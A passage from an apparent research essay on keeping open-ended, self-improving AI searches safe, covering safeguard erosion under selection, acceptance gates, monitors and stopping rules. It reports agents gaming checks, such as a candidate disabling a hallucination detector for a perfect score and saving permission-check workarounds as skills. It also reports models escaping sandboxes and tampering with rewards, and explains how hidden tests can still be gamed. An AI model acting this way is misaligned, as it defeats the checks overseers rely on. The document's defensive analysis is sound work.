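Some newer systems give human reviewers even less chance to approve tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that writes programming problems and trains on its own attempts to solve them. They present the absence of human-written problems as the main advantage because, they argue, experts cannot write good problems fast enough, and human problems might eventually teach a more capable model very little.

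In one type of problem, the model writes a program and an input, Python runs the program to find the output, and the model then has to predict that output by reasoning. The system also rewards the model for writing problems of suitable difficulty. If $\bar r$ is the share of its attempts that succeed, the reward for a valid problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

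A problem receives a reward of 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, 0.25 if the model solves it in six, and zero if the model always or never solves it. Python can verify that an answer is correct, but it can't determine whether practicing the problem will make the model more dangerous.

A person could reject a problem after Python has validated it and before the model learns from it. The program has already run by then, so approval cannot replace a sandbox. The model also writes a new batch of problems at every training step, so reading them all would delay each step.

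Zhao and colleagues report that a version built on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment", and they ask for future work on safety-aware training. They don't propose human approval of the problems, and it might not have helped, because the worrying text was in the model's reasoning.

### What a single task does not reveal

A reviewer who sees one task at a time might approve a series of harmless tasks that can together teach a harmful skill. In one OMNI-EPIC run, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The system then generated a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross it by building on a network from the earlier tasks. The same process could combine opening doors, avoiding moving vehicles and carrying objects into most of the skills a robot would need to steal from a guarded building.

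Some skills are useful for both good and bad purposes. Another OMNI-EPIC task has a robot search a two-story building for a box that represents a person, attach a tether to it and bring it back to the entrance. The description calls this a rescue, but a kidnapper could use the same skill. It would help to show reviewers the lineage of the network that will train on a task, including the skills it already has, though this would add to the three minutes.

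Training can also change abilities that the tasks do not cover. Zhao and colleagues found that practicing coding problems raised two models' average math scores by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points. A reviewer reading the coding problems could not have predicted the size of this gain, and a dangerous ability might improve in the same way.

Training on generated tasks can also weaken a model's safety training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models from Absolute Zero and from AgentGen, which writes planning tasks, before and after training on model-generated tasks. Every model became less safe on the tests, which covered harmful requests, risky code and unsafe actions by agents. When they tested two Absolute Zero models every ten steps during 200 steps of training, the share of safe responses declined gradually, so no single batch of problems seems to have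 been responsible. SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practicing where it recently failed, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

The problems in Absolute Zero are about programs, inputs and outputs, so a reviewer would probably have objected to few of them. Absolute Zero is therefore the best evidence that approving tasks one by one can miss something important. But comparing a model before and after training cannot show whether writing its own tasks caused the decline or whether any further training of this kind would have done the same.

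Another experiment by Shao and colleagues suggests that the source of the tasks may not matter much. They had a coding agent work through a human-checked version of SWE-bench and store summaries of strategies that worked. The underlying language model did not change. After three rounds, the agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of such requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The SWE-bench tasks were ordinary programming tasks that almost any reviewer would have approved, so operators need to test the agent as well as review its tasks.

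### What human choice can steer

Interactive evolution, in which people choose the parents, gives some evidence about how far human judgment can direct a search. In Picbreeder, a picture has descendants only if a visitor selects it, so human choice works much like approval of every task. Most possible pictures don't resemble real objects. Sheth and colleagues compare finding the ones that do to looking for needles in a haystack, and cite Picbreeder as showing that people can steer exploration toward results they value.

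Human selection works well in Picbreeder because a visitor can judge a picture at a glance, and the picture is the final product. A generated task takes longer to read, and the reviewer has to predict its effect on an agent. Picbreeder is therefore good evidence that people can steer visible qualities, but weak evidence that they can prevent hidden harm.

According to Ecoffet and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley (2014) combined human selection with novelty search, which favors candidates that differ from earlier ones, and found that human input made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing whether similar combinations could also make what the search produces safer. They warn that asking people to make every choice can be far too expensive, and want to know which kinds of input have the most influence. One option they mention is training a model on human preferences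 to guide the search.

In one OMNI experiment, GPT-3 labeled "gather wood" as boring for an agent that could already "collect wood". But the agent did not know that the two phrases meant the same thing, so it had to learn each one separately. Zhang and colleagues added this fact to GPT-3's instructions, and the median number of tasks learned rose from 307 to 393, about the same as with their own labels. This single edit corrected a whole class of judgments, which suggests that reviewers may achieve more by using the mistakes they find to improve the generator's instructions than by refusing tasks one at a time, although a bad edit would have an equally wide effect.

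### Screening without a person

A limit on distance from known safe behavior could also screen tasks automatically. To enforce such a limit, Sheth and colleagues point to several methods from reinforcement learning and robotics. One uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for an untried option and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The search may try option $x$ only if

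$$\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge h$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted safety score, $\sigma$ the uncertainty, $\beta$ the degree of caution and $h$ the minimum acceptable score.

Suppose the score is the distance in meters that a robot keeps from people, $h$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 2. A course with a predicted distance of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2 passes, because $0.8 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, which is above $h$. A less familiar course with a predicted distance of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.4 fails, because $1.0 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, which is below $h$. Each safe trial reduces the uncertainty about similar courses, so more of them can pass.

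The method assumes that similar options are about equally safe. This is reasonable for the height of a stump in POET, but much less so for generated code. Using a language model as the judge brings back the problem of checking its judgment. Sheth and colleagues also mention shielding, in which a separate program blocks unsafe actions as the agent attempts them. A shield could make a badly written task less dangerous to run, but the agent might still learn from the task's reward. All of these methods are only proposals for open-ended search, though researchers have used some of them elsewhere.

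Ecoffet and colleagues' selective discovery benchmark, which has wanted and forbidden categories, would measure how well a search can do such screening. It would use MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate found in each category. The search would control its direction mainly by choosing which categories supply parents. For example, if a search must find pictures of musical instruments but avoid weapons, it could stop breeding from pictures that begin to resemble a rifle.

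Avoiding forbidden categories can keep a search from finding a good candidate, because the route to it may pass through or near them. Avoidance can also require a very low risk per candidate. To have a 95% chance of evaluating no forbidden candidate among 10,000, a search must keep the risk for each one to about one in 195,000. Showing such a low risk by testing alone would take nearly 600,000 independent trials without a failure. That may be feasible for pictures, but for tasks it would take enormous resources if each trial meant training a robot.

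## How selection can remove safeguards

If candidates in a search can edit an agent's instructions and code, they can also edit the safeguards there, such as an instruction to ask before deleting a file or code that checks permissions or writes a log. Some of these edits will weaken a safeguard. The acceptance gate and the choice of parents then determine whether the weakened version spreads.

Selection can remove safeguards even if no candidate intends it. Safeguards usually add steps, such as asking for confirmation. If the score counts only finished tasks, candidates without the safeguard finish more of them and leave more descendants. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that both get around a permission check. One does it once and stores nothing, while the other saves the workaround as a reusable skill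 and earns a high score with it. Later workflows then reuse the skill, and a model trained on those workflows may inherit it.

### A small advantage over many generations

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 candidates lacks a safeguard, and that in each generation these candidates leave 10% more descendants than the others. If $p_t$ is their share of the population after $t$ generations, their odds grow by a factor of 1.1 each time:

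$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times 1.1^{\,t}$$

The odds that a member of the population lacks the safeguard start at 1 to 999 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Since $1.1^{100}$ is about 13,800, the odds after 100 generations are about 13.8 to 1, so about 93% of the population lacks the safeguard.

The early loss of a safeguard is easy to miss. After 20 generations, only 0.7% of candidates lack the safeguard, so a reviewer who reads ten at random has about a 6.5% chance of seeing one that lacks it. The share reaches 10.5% after 50 generations and passes one half at about generation 73.

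A smaller advantage takes much longer to matter. At 1% per generation, the variant's share is still below 0.3% after 100 generations. The variant may also die out by chance. If it starts as a single copy and each copy leaves a random number of offspring, averaging 1.1, the chance of this is about 82%. But deleting a line of text is such a simple edit that it will probably happen again, so dying out once may only delay the loss of the safeguard.

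In the Darwin Gödel Machine, candidates with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as parents. Of two childless candidates that score 0.50 and 0.55, the second is 24% more likely to be chosen. A safeguard that lowers a candidate's score by 0.05 would therefore tend to become rarer. However, each new child lowers its parent's chance of being chosen again, which slows the spread of candidates without the safeguard. The archive also keeps older candidates, so the safeguard would not disappear from the run.

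*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which agents generate variants of themselves and keep the one that an evaluator rates best. If the evaluator has the wrong target, generating more variants makes the agents reach the wrong behavior sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. This is a theorem about a simple model with two possible actions, so it explains the direction of the effect but can't be used to predict its size in a real search.

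### Digital organisms that behaved differently under test

Selection can defeat a test even when the candidates are far too simple to plan. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts, chosen from 90 submissions, of experiments that surprised the people who ran them. One concerns Avida, a system similar to Tierra in which self-copying programs compete for processor time.

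Charles Ofria wanted to study how Avida's organisms cope with mutations, without faster copying complicating the results. His software measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to behave differently in the test environment, so the test no longer measured how fast they copied themselves in the main population.

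Making the test more like the main environment helped but did not solve the problem. Ofria solved it by measuring each organism's copying rate in the main population and removing any that copied faster than their ancestors.

Ofria's filter itself favored any mutation that lowered an organism's replication rate in the test and raised it elsewhere. The organisms did not need to represent the test. This is a single anecdote, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. It also supports measuring candidates where they normally operate, though an operator may be very reluctant to measure a dangerous behavior there.

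### A perfect score without a repair

The Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment on invented tool results is a similar case with language models. Candidate 114 got the maximum score of 2.0 without fixing the fault, because its code no longer produced the record that the detector relied on.

An agent got full marks on a task only if it invented no results and used tools in every call to the language model. Zhang and colleagues chose only three tasks because an agent that invents results on one is likely to do so on the others.

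Candidate 96 made real progress, scoring 1.67, the average for an agent with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors first improved the logging, which made invented results easier to detect, and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed result from the text when no tool had run. A search based on score alone would still have ranked candidate 114 higher, and that candidate's descendants would have inherited the disabled detector.

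This is the most direct evidence that an open-ended search can reward the loss of a safeguard, because it comes from a real search with an archive. But it is one candidate in one run, and the score was based entirely on the detector's results. A search that scored something else would have been less likely to favor disabling the detector.

### Safeguards that cover for one another

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies how safeguards disappear when several prevent the same harm. Deleting one has almost no visible effect because the others still work. Liu and Long call such a deletion "masked".

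Their experiments evolve a harness, the prompts, notes and rules around a fixed language model. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, an agent logs in with details from its notes. Some tasks contain a trap, in which the notes hold another user's working password. The original harness has four safeguards against using it:

- Each note begins with its owner's name.
- The agent may use a noted login only if it matches the requester's own.
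- After logging in, the agent checks whose account it is in.
- A general rule forbids acting for anyone else.

So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations of these safeguards. They counted a combination as protected if the agent misused credentials in at most 5% of the trap tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model, either of the first two safeguards was enough on its own.

They then defined a harness's margin, the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would leave it unprotected. If $T$ is the current set of safeguards, $h(T')$ the harm rate with a smaller set $T'$, and $\tau$ the 5% threshold, the margin is

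$$m(T) = \min\{\,|T \setminus T'| : T' \subseteq T,\; h(T') > \tau\,\}$$

The original harness has a margin of 2, because the agent misuses credentials in 5.8% of trap tasks once the first two safeguards are gone.

The study covers 411 runs, each normally lasting eight generations. In 393 of them, software proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in each generation. An acceptance gate compared the parent and child on a batch of tasks, usually 40 with about four traps, and an accepted child replaced its parent. The table shows five of the ten gates that So and colleagues tried, with six runs each in AppWorld. The last column gives the rate of credential misuse when a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, used the final harnesses.

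| Gate | Accepts a child if | Runs that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | It solves more tasks than its parent | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Veto | Same, with no new harm on the batch's trap tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Audit veto | Same as greedy, with no new harm and at most 5% harm in 120 extra trials | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
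| Margin-aware | Same as greedy, and it stays protected without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired | A statistical test confirms that it solves more tasks | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, mostly by chance. It would have accepted about 36% of edits that changed nothing, because two identical harnesses rarely solve exactly the same number of tasks. The final harnesses did no better than the original on new ordinary tasks, solving 36% of them compared with the original's 40%.

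The three gates that ignored harm accepted 32 deletions that left the harness protected. None of the 114 trap tasks in the batches for those decisions showed any new harm, so nothing in those batches gave a warning.

### When a better test makes things worse

So and colleagues borrow two terms from population genetics. In drift, a deletion makes little difference to the score and chance decides whether it passes. In selection, the deletion really does help the agent solve more tasks. Let $g$ be the average gain on the batch, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the difference between child and parent on a task, and $n$ the number of tasks. With $z = g\sqrt{n}/\sigma$, the chances of acceptance are approximately

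$$P_{\text{greedy}} \approx \Phi(z), \qquad P_{\text{paired}} \approx \Phi(z - 1.645)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 corresponds to a 5% significance level. With no gain, the greedy gate accepts about half of all deletions (fewer in practice, because it rejects ties) and the paired gate accepts 5%.

The paired gate offers much less protection when a deletion is useful. Suppose the gain is 10 percentage points and $\sigma$ is 0.4. The gate accepts the deletion about 30% of the time with 20 tasks, 47% with 40 tasks and 86% with 120 tasks. More data makes the test better at detecting real improvements, including those that come from removing a safeguard.

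In experiments by So and colleagues, larger task batches made selection more likely to remove a safeguard. The agent worked in OpsSim, a simulated operations service, where it had to delete old entries without deleting ones still in use. The safeguard had it ask the owner first, which lowered its success because some owners never replied. When the safeguard lowered success by 15 points, all six paired runs with 20-task batches stayed protected, while all six with 40-task batches lost protection. When it lowered success by about 3 points, all six runs with 40-task batches stayed protected, while five of the six with 120-task batches lost protection. The larger batches repeated some tasks, so this last comparison is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

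Language models that freely rewrite a harness seldom delete a whole safeguard and are more likely to narrow it. One rewrite required the agent to check the account after login only if it already doubted who owned the password. When it was the only safeguard, this version let misuse through in 63% of trials, compared with 38% for the original wording.

A lost safety margin may become visible only when the operator changes the model. One run accepted three deletions under the veto gate and ended with 2.5% misuse. With Qwen3-30B, the same harness led to 57.5% misuse, because the weaker model relied mainly on a safeguard that the run had deleted. An operator might switch to a weaker model to save money, in which case So and colleagues recommend testing the harness again.

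Those figures partly reflect the weakness of Qwen3-30B, which solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks. With two stronger models, lost margin made a difference of only 2.5 percentage points among harnesses that were still protected with DeepSeek. Most runs also proposed a deletion in every generation, so they show how gates respond to deletions, not how often real searches lose safeguards. These runs had no archive, so they could not return to an earlier harness. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's acceptance gate is looser than any of the ten gates tested, since it admits any candidate that compiles and can still edit code.

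### Copying whatever scored well before

Something similar can happen inside a single agent that remembers which actions earned good ratings. Shao and colleagues call unintended harmful change of this kind "misevolution". They wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had scored well, even though this went against the interests of the user or the business. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a medical agent, offered a user who had been shot only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply.

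In tests, agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused potentially vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases. They failed to recognize and reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93% of the time.

These results show that self-evolving agents can be unsafe, but they don't all show that evolution made the agents worse. The researchers wrote the histories in the 40 cases themselves, and the 93% figure may reflect a weakness that the models had from the start. The coding agent's drop in refusals is better evidence of decline because it comes from comparing the same agent before and after it stored its own strategies. But this comparison doesn't isolate selection as the cause, since the stored strategies may instead have reduced refusals by shifting the model's attention toward finishing the task.

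### Keeping safeguards out of reach

The most obvious remedy is to put the safeguards where candidates can't edit them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an experiment that did this. The agent could rewrite its own harness, but a fixed interface executed its commands and a separate check accepted only edits to the harness. Another program scanned evaluation records for signs that the agent had obtained answers without doing the task. The paper also recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

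So and colleagues tested a narrower version of this remedy. In four runs where a language model rewrote the harness freely, they restored the safety text to its original wording before each evaluation. Misuse with the weaker model was only 1.9%. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than under any other gate in the free-rewriting runs, so the restriction evidently left plenty of room for improvement.

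A harness's behavior can still change when its safety text is fixed. One of the four final harnesses had gained a tip, outside the protected text, that discouraged extra account checks. With GEPA, an existing program for optimizing prompts, So and colleagues found a related problem. All three of its final harnesses kept the safety rules word for word, so a check for missing rules would have found nothing wrong, but two had turned the notes into instructions to log in with the stored passwords. With the weaker model, those two led to misuse in 2 and 5 of 40 trials, compared with none in 80 for the original. These numbers are small.

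The operator also has to know what to protect. In the hardest version of OpsSim, protecting only the rule about asking the owner kept all six runs safe and lowered success by about 5 points. So and colleagues could choose that rule because they had already tested every combination of safeguards. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment, the detector was outside the agents' code but depended on a record inside it.

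Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part that it cannot modify and that could evaluate and halt the rest. They mention this in a single sentence as an option worth exploring, and they don't offer a design or a test. This part would not protect against harms that its criteria don't cover, and the criteria would probably miss more harms as candidates became more unusual.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents cannot modify the procedures that maintain the archive and choose parents. Zhang and colleagues attribute this restriction to a limited computing budget, so a larger budget could lead to its removal, even though it also helps with safety.

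### Hiding the tests

Hiding a test can make gaming less frequent, but it does not rule it out. Candidate 114 defeated a detector whose code it could not see, and Avida's organisms got around Ofria's test without a description of it.

A hidden test still affects the search if its results decide which candidates survive. Suppose a faulty candidate has a 1% chance of passing. Among 500 independently generated faulty candidates, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 99.3%. If the trait that let them pass is heritable, their descendants will pass more often, even though no candidate has read the test.

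Changing the test regularly makes it harder for a lineage to fit one version. The operator can also keep a second test whose results never influence the choice of parents, as in *Hyperagents*. This gives a less biased measure of the final candidates but does not protect the run itself.

### Putting safety into the score

Selection can also favor safety. AgentBreeder, by Rosser and Foerster, uses evolutionary search to find safer scaffolds, the arrangements of prompts and agents built around language models. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), it achieved a 79.4% "safety uplift". This measured gain is the most encouraging evidence that selection can improve safety, though it reveals little about harms the safety tests leave out. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) proposes a similar step, adding safety tests to the benchmarks that each new agent must pass before it can modify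 its successor, but it reports no trial of the idea.

How the score combines safety and performance matters a great deal. One simple way is to subtract a penalty for harm:

$$\text{change in score} = \Delta\text{success} - \lambda\,\Delta\text{harm}$$

With $\lambda = 5$, a gain of 10 points in success outweighs any increase in harm smaller than 2 points. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the increase in harm that the same gain can outweigh, and a fixed limit on harm rules out any candidate that exceeds it, however large the gain. Gong and colleagues recommend including security checks in selection, much as other evolutionary searches reject candidates that break a constraint.

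When So and colleagues recalculated their gates' past decisions with this penalty, the effect depended on the type of deletion. In AppWorld, a penalty of $\lambda = 5$ reduced the acceptance of deletions that left the harness unprotected from 42% to 19%, but reduced the acceptance of masked deletions only from 57% to 56%. A score can penalize only harm that appears in the test, and masked deletions cause almost no harm there.

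The margin-aware gate deals with this by testing each child several times, with a different safeguard removed each time. In AppWorld it kept all six runs protected without reducing success, but it needed 30 extra trials for each safeguard. In the hardest version of OpsSim it also kept every run protected, but success was 35 points lower than with the greedy gate. The gate does not protect the wording of each safeguard, and in all three runs where a language model rewrote the harness freely, it let the rule about matching logins weaken.

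### Repairing every descendant

None of these remedies helps candidates that have already inherited a fault. The operator would have to trace and test the descendants, as after any alarm, and also stop them from becoming parents and restore the missing safeguard in each one.

Each descendant needs its own test. Some may have lost the fault through later edits, and Gong and colleagues point out that similar failures in several descendants don't prove that the failures share a source. Deleting the original candidate may not remove its effects from the skills, workflows or models derived from it. Gong and colleagues cite research in which a model passed on a trait through training data that did not visibly contain it, so reading the data may not reveal the problem. An ordinary lineage record would miss this route unless it listed which candidates produced the training data.

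Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing descendants, so this remedy remains mostly a proposal. Gong and colleagues mention one method under study, MemTX, which separates writing something to an agent's memory from accepting it as true and records what depends on each entry. These records would make it easier to withdraw a false entry and everything derived from it.

Repair also leaves the original selection pressure in place unless the operator changes the score or the acceptance gate. Suppose a repair restores the safeguard in 999 of 1,000 candidates but misses one whose descendants still have a 10% advantage. The population is back where the earlier calculation began, and unless chance eliminates that lineage, about 93% of candidates will lack the safeguard after another 100 generations.

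## Rules for stopping a run

An open-ended search has no goal that would end it, so someone has to choose when it stops. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run ended after 80 iterations because its designers had set that number, not because of anything about the candidates. The run took about two weeks and cost a lot in language-model fees, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further improvement.

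### Four kinds of stop

An operator can pause a run by starting no new cycles and leaving the archive, logs and evaluator unchanged, so that the search can later continue from the same point. A pause needs a rule for candidates that are already running. Letting them finish saves their work, but makes no sense if one of them set off the alarm.

Ending a run means permanently shutting down its programs and canceling its passwords. Operators usually keep the archive for study, and anyone with a copy could restart the search from it, so whether the run stays ended depends on how well the operator controls those files.

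Rolling back restores an earlier archive and discards everything since. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback in ordinary AI training. In February 2026, while the company was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, staff noticed that the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training environments. Without the changes, the model could easily have learned the habits again.

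Three days of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run would cover about 17 candidates. The operator of a search would also have to restore the evaluator, the instructions and any shared notes, because the fault may have spread to them.

Quarantine stops only one lineage. The suspect candidate and its descendants can no longer run or become parents, while the rest of the search continues. This disrupts the run least, but it works only if the operator knows where the fault has spread. In *Hyperagents*, for example, a candidate can read the whole archive, so the operator would have to hide the suspect files and check any candidate that had already read them. If it is unclear how far a fault has spread, the operator should pause the whole run, trace the fault, and then quarantine the lineage.

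### Six reasons to stop

| Reason | Who or what decides | What must be true before a restart | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The time or computing budget runs out | A timer or counter that candidates cannot edit | A person has reviewed the results and granted a new budget | Used in open-ended experiments |
| A tripwire raises an alarm | Software pauses the run or calls people who can | The alarm was false, or people have repaired the cause and checked the descendants | Used in ordinary AI training |
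| A candidate reaches a capability threshold | The people who run the capability tests | The safeguards meet the standard for the new level | Used in ordinary AI development |
| Estimated risk exceeds a limit | A reviewer from outside the experiment | New evidence or tighter restrictions have lowered the estimate | Proposed |
| Overseers cannot explain new candidates | Reviewers, using a prediction test | Reviewers pass the test on fresh candidates | Proposed in outline |
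| Too much work is waiting for review | A counter on the queue | Reviewers have cleared the queue and can keep up | Used in ordinary AI training |

A fixed limit on iterations or running time is the easiest stopping rule to enforce because it doesn't depend on detecting danger. The Darwin Gödel Machine limited the number of iterations in the whole run and set a strict time limit for each execution. A run also needs other stopping rules, because a harmful candidate can appear well before the run reaches its limit.

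The operator has to decide what to do when nobody is sure whether an alarm is real. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's rule for its own training runs. If monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% as much as the model activity it watches.

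A capability threshold stops work because of what a system can do, even if it has done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's definition of a "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might be that capable. The company extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard.

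In an open-ended search, the operator would have to test whole candidates, including their tools and instructions, and repeat the tests as the search improved them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved a great deal while their language model stayed the same, so testing the language model alone would not be enough.

Estimated risk, as Sheth and colleagues use the term, depends on what the observer knows, so an observer who has not noticed a flaw will expect little harm from it. The operator can allow for this by using the highest risk that the evidence doesn't rule out. If a candidate completes 300 trials without a harmful act, its true rate of harmful acts could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a harmful act. Under this rule, a run would often stop only because nobody had shown that its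 candidates were safe enough.

The fifth rule needs a definition of "explain". One option is to have reviewers read the code changes in ten new candidates and predict how each will behave on a test. The run pauses if they predict fewer than eight correctly. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time would trigger a false pause in about 7% of these reviews, while reviewers who are right half the time would trigger a pause in about 95%. Sheth and colleagues propose complexity budgets for a related purpose but do not develop them into a halting criterion.

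A backlog matters if the search keeps using unreviewed work. Suppose a search writes 120 tasks a day and people can review 100. After 30 days, 600 tasks are waiting, so a new task waits six days for review, and agents may train on it in the meantime.

In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules its models train on, faster than it could check them. Software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of these environments, and each flagged one had to be fixed and pass review again before it could return to training.

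A later experiment suggests that this was worth the delay. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. Because all 80 environments were flawed, the experiment is weaker evidence about training runs where only a few flawed environments slip through.

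### What no checker can decide

All six rules depend on something that people can count or test during the run. No general procedure can correctly determine from the code of every program whether it will ever do a particular harmful thing, although checking candidates this way before running them would be better.

To see why, suppose that someone has written a perfect checker. It reads any program and correctly reports whether that program will ever delete a certain file. Now take any program $P$ and write a new program $Q$ with two steps:

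1. Simulate $P$, so that nothing $P$ does affects real files.
2. If $P$ finishes, delete the file.

$Q$ deletes the file exactly when $P$ finishes, so anyone could find out whether $P$ finishes by applying the checker to $Q$. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will finish, and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

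Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can always determine correctly from a program's code whether the program has it. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies the same reasoning to harm. It describes a program that runs another program and harms people only after the other program finishes, so a perfect test for harm would also determine whether the other program finishes.

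These results rule out a checker that is always right about every possible program, but they don't prevent people from proving that a particular program is safe. They also don't apply to sufficiently restricted programs. For example, if a candidate may only submit a fixed list of 100 commands, with no loops or conditions, a checker can search the list for forbidden commands.

Even an ordinary program is restricted in theory, because every real computer has limited memory. A program with $b$ bits of memory, no randomness and no outside input must finish or start repeating itself within $2^b$ steps. But with only 300 bits, that limit exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so watching for the repetition is impractical.

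A checker that can return "unknown" can also be useful. The operator would then run only the candidates that the checker has proved safe, which would exclude many harmless ones. Some safeguards need no prediction. A container that denies access to a file protects it whatever the program does, as long as the container has no flaw. A timer can stop any program after ten minutes without anyone knowing what it would do next, though it offers no protection during those ten minutes.

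In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent's code alone isn't enough to predict whether a change will help. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new testing tool could confuse a coding agent on some tasks, even if it seems certain to help, depending on how the agent's language model was trained.

Tests before use can miss important behavior. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of such severe misalignment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. Both cases support stopping rules that respond to what happens during a run, in addition to tests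 beforehand.

### The cost of noticing late

A rule based on observation can stop a run only after a reviewer or automated monitor detects a problem, and a faulty candidate may reproduce in the meantime. Suppose reviewers have a 20% chance of noticing a fault in each generation. On average, they take $1/0.2 = 5$ generations to notice it. A faulty lineage that starts with one candidate and grows 1.5-fold per generation has about eight members after five generations ($1.5^5 \approx 7.6$).

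Some faults last much longer than the average. About 11% survive ten generations without detection, by which time the lineage has 58 members. About 1% survive twenty, when it has more than 3,300. Let $d$ be the chance of detection in each generation and $r$ the growth factor. The average size of the lineage when reviewers notice the fault is

$$\frac{d\,r}{1-(1-d)\,r} \qquad \text{if } (1-d)\,r < 1$$

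In the example, $(1-d)\,r = 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$, so the condition fails. The rare faults that survive for a long time then dominate the average, which is infinite unless something else limits the lineage. Raising the chance of detection to 40% would bring the average down to 6.

A fixed budget of generations can provide the missing limit. If the run always stops after ten generations, the faulty lineage has an average of 14 members by the time reviewers notice it or the run stops. With a limit of twenty generations, the average is 94. Frequent scheduled stops are therefore most valuable when detection is poor.

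Waiting before a new candidate can become a parent also helps. Suppose reviewers have a 20% chance of noticing the fault each day. If a generation takes two days instead of one, their chance per generation rises to 36%, and the average size of the lineage when they notice it becomes 13.5. However, the search runs half as fast.

Anthropic introduced a similar delay in November 2026, for whole models rather than candidates in a search. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days.

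These calculations assume that the chance of detection stays the same as the lineage grows. If reviewers had an independent 20% chance of catching each member, they would have an 83% chance of catching at least one of eight. However, the members share the faulty code, so whatever hid the fault in one may well hide it in all of them.

Responding to a concern also takes time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern, and staff may then take another 30 minutes to decide what to do. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a candidate about every four hours, so an hour's delay would hardly matter. A search that produces one every second would create 3,600 more in that hour. An operator should therefore limit how many candidates a run can produce during the delay, as well as how many minutes the delay can last.

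### Stopping while nobody is watching

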